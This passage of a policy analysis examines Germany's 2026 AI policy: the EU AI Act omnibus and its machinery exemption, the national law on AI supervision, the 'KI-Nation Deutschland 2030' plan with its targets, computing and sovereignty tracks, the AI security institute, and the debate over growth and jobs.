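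Ståhl and Romani (2026), writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, argue against the exemption in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake. Without records, nobody could establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific duties, and that standards can explain a legal duty but cannot create one.

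They also write that the AI Act's duties "no longer apply" to safety components in machinery, but these duties had never applied. Under the original timetable they would have begun in August 2027, so if the Commission keeps its deadline, workers will wait a year longer for them, as they will for other products under Annex I. The more serious risk is that the Commission misses its deadline. Unlike the duties for lifts, which will start automatically in August 2028, those for robots need a delegated act first. The EU passed the omnibus because preparations for the AI Act had fallen behind, so another delay is quite possible.

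Who was right will depend largely on what that act contains. If the Commission carries over every duty, manufacturers will save some paperwork and workers will lose little. If it carries over less, manufacturers will save more paperwork, but this will weaken the "consistent" level of protection that the EU promises in the regulation.

The European consumer organisation BEUC has a wider fear, that the Commission could later use delegated acts to weaken the rules for other products. netzpolitik.org described this power as a back door to deregulation. The power covers most of the duties on providers, but the Commission may use it only where a product law protects people at least as well, and Parliament and the Council can each block an act. How safe this is depends on how strictly they judge whether a product law's protection is equal.

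Other critics think the EU changed too little. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that the EU had only gained time. Kai Zenner, who advises a German member of the European Parliament, told Bracy that these "minor steps" would not solve the structural problems.

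This is largely correct for hiring software and the other systems in Annex III, but less so for machinery, where the EU changed which law applies. Most of the duties for Annex III systems are unchanged and only start later. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, governments will be able to make the same case for another delay. The business weekly WirtschaftsWoche, cited by Hannover Messe, asked whether the deal was a breakthrough for industrial AI or merely the end of a convenient excuse.

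### Germany's own late law

While Germany was asking for more time in Brussels, it missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. The deadline fell less than three months after Merz took office. The government had a first draft of the implementing bill on 12 September, according to Heuking's *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026), but the cabinet did not adopt the bill until 11 February 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Federal Government draft bill to implement EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. The EU later gave the late appointment of national authorities, to which Germany had contributed, as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

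Wildberger presented the bill to the Bundestag on 20 March. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Wildberger, 2026), he described a Munich founder whose AI makes production up to 20 percent more efficient. He said her first customer was in the United States because the legal framework there was faster and implementation easier. This is weak evidence against the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply and would not normally cover software that only improves efficiency. Wildberger also called safety "our moat" and expected trustworthiness to become a decisive advantage in regulated fields, including industry, but a month later Merz asked for industry to be exempt from the Act.

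The minister promised a law without extra German duties and without a new "AI super-authority". The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) adds neither. As in the previous government's draft, existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already oversee, and the Federal Network Agency is responsible wherever the law names no other authority. The agency also receives complaints, runs a test environment and hosts a centre that advises other authorities and coordinates their work. The financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated financial services, and the states supervise their own public bodies. The machinery authorities remain responsible for the robot and can ask the agency's centre for expert help.

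Companies can therefore keep dealing with the authorities they know, but the coalition had also promised to avoid fragmented supervision. In March the Bundesrat asked for the Federal Network Agency to supervise AI in regulated products too, but the government did not adopt this change (Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026). Wildberger had already told parliament that any further centralisation had to be compatible with the constitution. In an expert statement to the Bundestag, Kilian (2026) approved of BaFin's role but criticised the division between federal and state authorities as fragmentation. Simmons & Simmons note that the law provides no binding way to settle disputes between authorities that interpret the AI Act differently, whereas EU data protection law does.

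The data protection authorities had offered to supervise AI, but they did not get the role and keep only their existing powers. For the most sensitive uses, such as policing, border control and the courts, the AI Act requires supervisors as independent as data protection authorities. Germany created a new chamber for these uses within the Federal Network Agency. Its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents, who take no instructions when they act as the chamber. According to Simmons & Simmons, critics doubt whether the chamber is independent enough. The law firm also considers it unsettled whether the Act allows a state to give this task to a new body.

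The law also limits supervision of the state. It provides for no fines against public bodies. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the AI Act, it needs the finance ministry's agreement to act. If the two cannot agree in time, the case passes to the finance ministry, which would be supervising its own administration.

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026 and the Bundesrat consented on 10 July, after an attempt to call the mediation committee had failed, as Pappelbaum reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). The law entered into force on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline. The agency announced in *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2026) that it was taking up its role immediately. Under the omnibus, the EU's AI Office, rather than the agency, is responsible for most systems whose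 provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including many of the large chatbots. The new chamber must send the Bundestag its first annual report by 31 March 2027.

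## 2026: computing capacity, an AI security institute and the plan for an "AI nation" by 2030

A new federal AI taskforce first met on 2 July 2026, eight days before the Bundesrat approved Germany's law on AI supervision. Its work led to *KI-Nation Deutschland 2030*, a 39-page plan that the government published at its Digital Summit in Berlin on 2 November. In the plan, the ministries agreed on 18 measures and on targets for AI use, computing capacity and advanced models, but committed no new money.

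Wildberger had made the case for such a plan in March, in his speech on the AI supervision law. He told the Bundestag that Germany must build AI, not simply buy and use it. He also said that the values built into AI determine whose interests it serves and whose power it strengthens, according to the Bundesregierung's *Bulletin Nr. 30-1* (2026). On the BMDS website, he says AI will drive growth "only for those who build it, not just buy it". The plan is less strict, since it relies on American models for now.

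### How the ministries wrote the plan

The National Security Council, a cabinet committee under Merz, commissioned the taskforce. Markus Richter, a state secretary in the Digital Ministry, leads it. Six working groups inside the government drew up goals by the autumn, and in October the ministries turned them into a joint report. The report covers society, security, the use of AI, infrastructure, talent and "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models. These details come from Grams IT's *KI-Nation 2030* (2026), a critical but thorough blog post by Christian Grams.

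*Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (Menzel, 2026) describes the result as the government's first joint roadmap on AI. The ministries needed one because they shared responsibility for AI without a clear lead. The taskforce will now meet at least quarterly at the level of state secretaries, the most senior officials below a minister, to monitor progress (Hesse, 2026, *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden*). Officials of that rank can settle many disputes between ministries. But Richter cannot give another ministry orders or spend its budget, so the Digital Ministry has gained a coordinating role and little direct power.

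The ministries admit in the plan that they had lacked a common understanding of what an "AI nation" was. Grams IT says the government took a year and a half to define its own goal.

### The targets for 2030

Grams IT counted 46 indicators in the plan, not all of which have a target value. These are among the targets for 2030:

| Area | Target |
|---|---|
| Large companies | At least 80 percent use AI |
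| Small and medium-sized companies | At least 55 percent use AI |
| Economic output | At least 10 percent is AI-based |
| Federal authorities | At least 90 percent have one or more AI applications in productive use |
| Population | At least 80 percent use AI in everyday life |
| AI data centres | Four times the capacity of 2025 |
| Time from application to operation of a data centre | At most two and a half years |
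| Frontier AI labs | Germany takes part in at least three European labs |

The target for smaller companies is less demanding than it looks. If the share of German firms that use AI kept rising at its 2023–2025 rate, it would reach 55 percent by about 2030 without any new policy. Most of these firms are small or medium-sized. In its roadmap, the research ministry had set the more demanding goal of having over half of smaller manufacturers use AI in their core processes by 2029.

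The target for federal authorities is also easy to meet on paper, because an authority that regularly uses a single translation program would count. It measures how widely AI is used, not whether citizens get decisions faster or with fewer mistakes.

The research ministry wanted at least three European frontier labs by 2028. The government's new plan requires German participation and extends the deadline to 2030.

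The target year, 2030, falls after the current parliamentary term ends in 2029, so voters will judge the government before most of its targets can be assessed. According to *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026), the ministries consider the next 12 to 18 months especially important if Germany is to become a "sovereign AI nation" and narrow the gap with the United States and China. By that reasoning, most of the decisive steps would have to come in 2027.

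### Four times the computing capacity

In July, Wildberger urged companies and investors to see the expansion of data centres as a great opportunity (*Wildberger fordert mehr Rechenzentren für KI-Boom*, 2026). Merz announced more AI infrastructure and computing capacity at the Digital Summit (*Merz kündigt Ausbau der KI-Infrastruktur an*, 2026).

The plan aims to quadruple capacity from its 2025 level, an increase of 300 percent. Grams IT reports the target without a unit, so it could mean electrical power or computing power. Operators usually measure a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts, but newer AI chips do more computing with the same electricity. Quadrupling the megawatts would therefore give Germany much more than four times the computing power. Quadrupling only the computing power would require fewer new buildings and less electricity. In either case, capacity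 would have to grow by about 32 percent a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030.

The permit target limits the time available. If a data centre takes two and a half years from application to operation, its builder has to apply by mid-2028 for it to be running by the end of 2030.

The federal government controls only part of this process. Local authorities issue building permits, and grid operators connect sites to the electricity network. The plan does not oblige states or municipalities to act, although the ministries acknowledge that they need every level of government to contribute. This probably matters most for the permit target, since a slow building office can delay a project that the Digital Ministry, the investor and the grid operator all want.

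The data centre strategy and the AI gigafactory also appear in the plan, but both are older projects.

### Access to the best models

At the summit on digital sovereignty in November 2025, Merz and Macron called for more independence from the United States and China. A year later, the German government wants to secure access to the leading American models while supporting alternatives. In *Im Takt der Wirtschaft*, Leisegang (2026) regards this as a retreat from that aim, with American models serving as a kind of bridge.

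A German company normally uses a leading American model over the internet and has no copy of it. If the provider ends the service, or the US government orders it to, the company has to find another model and adapt its software. *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, adds the economic risk that profits and know-how will flow abroad. But the ministries doubt that Europe can match the best American models soon, and the group finds this doubt understandable given the money and talent available in the United States and China.

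The plan therefore has four tracks:

- "sovereign" access to the most capable models in the world
- European models, developed together with partner countries that share Europe's values, as a fallback
- highly specialised models for industries in which German companies have exclusive data and expertise
- research on new AI and chip designs that could let Germany skip a stage of development

"Sovereign" access is the least clear of these. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie reads it as a new label for continued reliance on US providers. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI*, Wildberger said in an interview on 1 December that digital sovereignty did not exclude partnerships with the United States, and that it meant secure systems in which users control their own data, combined with key European technologies. This would protect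 a company's data from its provider but would not keep the model available if the provider withdrew it, which is why the European fallback is important.

For the fallback, Germany has formed a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" with Canada. Its main result so far, according to *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission* (Menhard, 2026), is that the Canadian company Cohere bought the German AI start-up Aleph Alpha. The takeover fits the plan, which explicitly allows partners outside Europe, and may strengthen a supplier outside the United States. But German users would still depend on a foreign company, which Menhard describes as closed-source.

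Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, told Menhard that only open-source models and applications give users full control. This is a strong argument for having open models as a fallback, because anyone with a copy can keep running it whatever the developer decides. But someone still has to pay for the chips it needs and for its further development.

Specialised industrial models have the broadest support. Grams IT, otherwise scathing about the plan, calls them a good idea for a country with little money. A motion published by the Bundestag also argues that Germany's success does not depend only on the race for ever larger models, and that specialised ones have great potential. It adds that many German and European AI start-ups lack the capital to develop and grow.

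The government also wants companies to share more data, and it wants the EU to make it easier for AI providers to train models on personal data. Leisegang objects that weaker data protection would mainly help the dominant American and Chinese companies, at the expense of people's rights. He is probably right about who would gain most, since a change in EU law would apply to every provider in the market and the largest are best able to use more data. The change matters less for industrial models, because much of the data recorded by machine tools and chemical plants is not personal.

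### The AI security institute

In June 2026, the industry association Bitkom called for an independent German AI Security Institute modelled on Britain's, according to Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026). The British institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Bitkom wanted the German one to help the government understand what modern AI systems can do, identify risks early and base security decisions on technical evidence.

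A month later, Bitkom (2026) went further and asked the government to make preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) an immediate national priority. It defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses humans in all or nearly all cognitive abilities. The association considers it plausible, but not certain, that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier, and expects effects at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution in a much shorter time. Bitkom had long pressed for fewer digital rules, so concern about very capable models was not limited to critics of the industry.

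The government had announced the AI security institute (AISI) before the Digital Summit. It is linked to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority. All ministries confirm in the plan that they want to expand it. The institute is the first institution for the coalition agreement's promise of "AI Safety", which the agreement mentioned only briefly and did not define.

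The connection with the BSI makes sense for cyberattacks. Wildberger told the news agency dpa in the December interview that AI and autonomous systems were changing the scale and speed of such attacks. He cited the recent manipulation of networked cooling systems in supermarkets as a reason to close known security gaps.

But the BSI is not the independent body that Bitkom had asked for, and in November it was still unclear how substantial the institute would be. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie warned that the institute must not remain just a name and a few BSI posts that the government has combined "virtually". The warning is justified, because testing a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation, especially before release. Staff who keep their old jobs would have little time for this work.

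### Old measures and no new money

The ministries state in the plan that its targets and measures are not funding decisions and do not pre-empt the budget. Grams IT describes this as "zero euros" and cites the trade newspaper ZfK, which wrote of 18 measures without a price tag. That is accurate only for new commitments, because several of the measures, including the European project on industrial AI, have their own budgets. A taskforce of officials could not have promised new money anyway, since parliament decides on the budget.

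The lack of money is still a problem by the government's own standards. The ministries put private AI investment in 2025 at about 286 billion dollars in the United States and 3.9 billion in Germany, a ratio of 73 to one. The American economy is about six times as large, so the gap is roughly twelvefold relative to economic size. The expert commission's figures for public and private spending in 2023 showed a much narrower gap, but investment in the United States has grown very quickly since then. Germany is behind on both measures, and the ministries propose no sum for closing the gap.

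The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie also found many familiar projects in the plan. Besides data centres and gigafactories, the plan lists shared data spaces, a more diverse supply of semiconductors, easier immigration for skilled workers, and EU cybersecurity laws that Germany has to implement anyway. The group concludes that the government has relabelled much of its existing policy as AI policy, and that the measures hardly match the emergency the ministries describe. Its criticism is sound, although a joint list could help ministries that had worked on AI separately see where two programmes overlap or where none exists.

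The group is most puzzled that the plan hardly mentions EU law, such as the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest online platforms, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which concerns Europe's computing infrastructure. The omission is striking because the government had spent a year campaigning to change the AI Act. One possible reason is that all ministries had to agree on the text, and the coalition parties had disagreed about revising the Act since their first negotiations. Leaving out the rules avoids that dispute, but companies can't tell from the plan what Germany will ask for next in Brussels.

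### "Team Yes" and "Team No"

At the Digital Summit, Merz unexpectedly spoke of an "epochal change" that would shift power and resources, and said that politics had to follow the rhythm of human life. In *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie welcomed his statement that AI is social policy but noted that civil society and critics were barely represented at the event. Menhard reports that the organisers had either not invited such groups or moved them to side events. In 2025, the coalition had promised them "appropriate participation".

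Not all of the critics wanted less AI. Kai Dittmann of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, which takes legal action to defend civil rights, wanted to discuss how easily people can reach an authority online and whether it protects their privacy. He said "CEOs on a state-funded stage" should not be the main people answering the question of who benefits from AI. Horstmann felt there was no debate about what Germany wants to use AI for and what it does not.

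Wildberger answered such doubts in his keynote on the second day by dividing the debate into "Team Yes" and "Team No". Team Yes believes that prosperity, growth, sovereignty and democracy all depend on mastering AI, so Germany must speed up now to be able to deal with everything else later. He counted himself in Team Yes and invited everyone to join.

The slogan has a serious argument behind it, which is that a country that develops no AI of its own has less influence over how others design it, as Wildberger said in March. But his division leaves no place for people like Horstmann, who represents software companies and wants Germany to use AI that it can control. Her question about the purpose of AI is also close to his remark in March about whose interests it serves. In Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026), Wildberger appears more conciliatory and wants to bring people along.

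Menhard suspects that Wildberger's personal connections to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also contributed to the summit's one-sidedness, and cites research on them by the watchdog group LobbyControl. She offers no evidence that these connections influenced the programme, and the government's wish for economic growth explains the one-sidedness well enough.

### Growth first

In the dpa interview of 1 December, Wildberger called growth rates above the "four or five percent" that some forecast "totally realistic" and said that many jobs could follow. His condition was that Germany use AI far more widely in producing goods and services. He considers the whole country, not only the state, too slow in doing so.

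These figures are very high for Germany, whose economy has grown by more than four percent only once this century, in 2010, as it recovered from the financial crisis. They are also well above the estimates in the studies the government has relied on. Even the highest estimate in the research ministry's roadmap would add only about one percentage point to annual growth. Wildberger may be right that AI will add more, particularly if it keeps improving quickly, but the plan is unlikely to produce such a jump when its target for smaller companies roughly follows the existing trend.

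He was more worried about young people. In some industries, he said, employers have become reluctant to hire because machines already do certain tasks better. He called the start of working life the greatest social challenge of the AI age and a "task for a generation". He asked for new concepts and "a different contract" so that young people still gain work experience. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung reports no specific measure.

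Wildberger considers it too early to debate an unconditional basic income. He thinks Germany must first use AI to create growth, then use that growth to help people through the change. This order suits workers whose jobs change slowly, because tax revenue may rise before they need retraining. It is less suitable for school leavers and graduates, because the growth meant to fund help has yet to arrive and Wildberger himself says some employers are already holding back on hiring.
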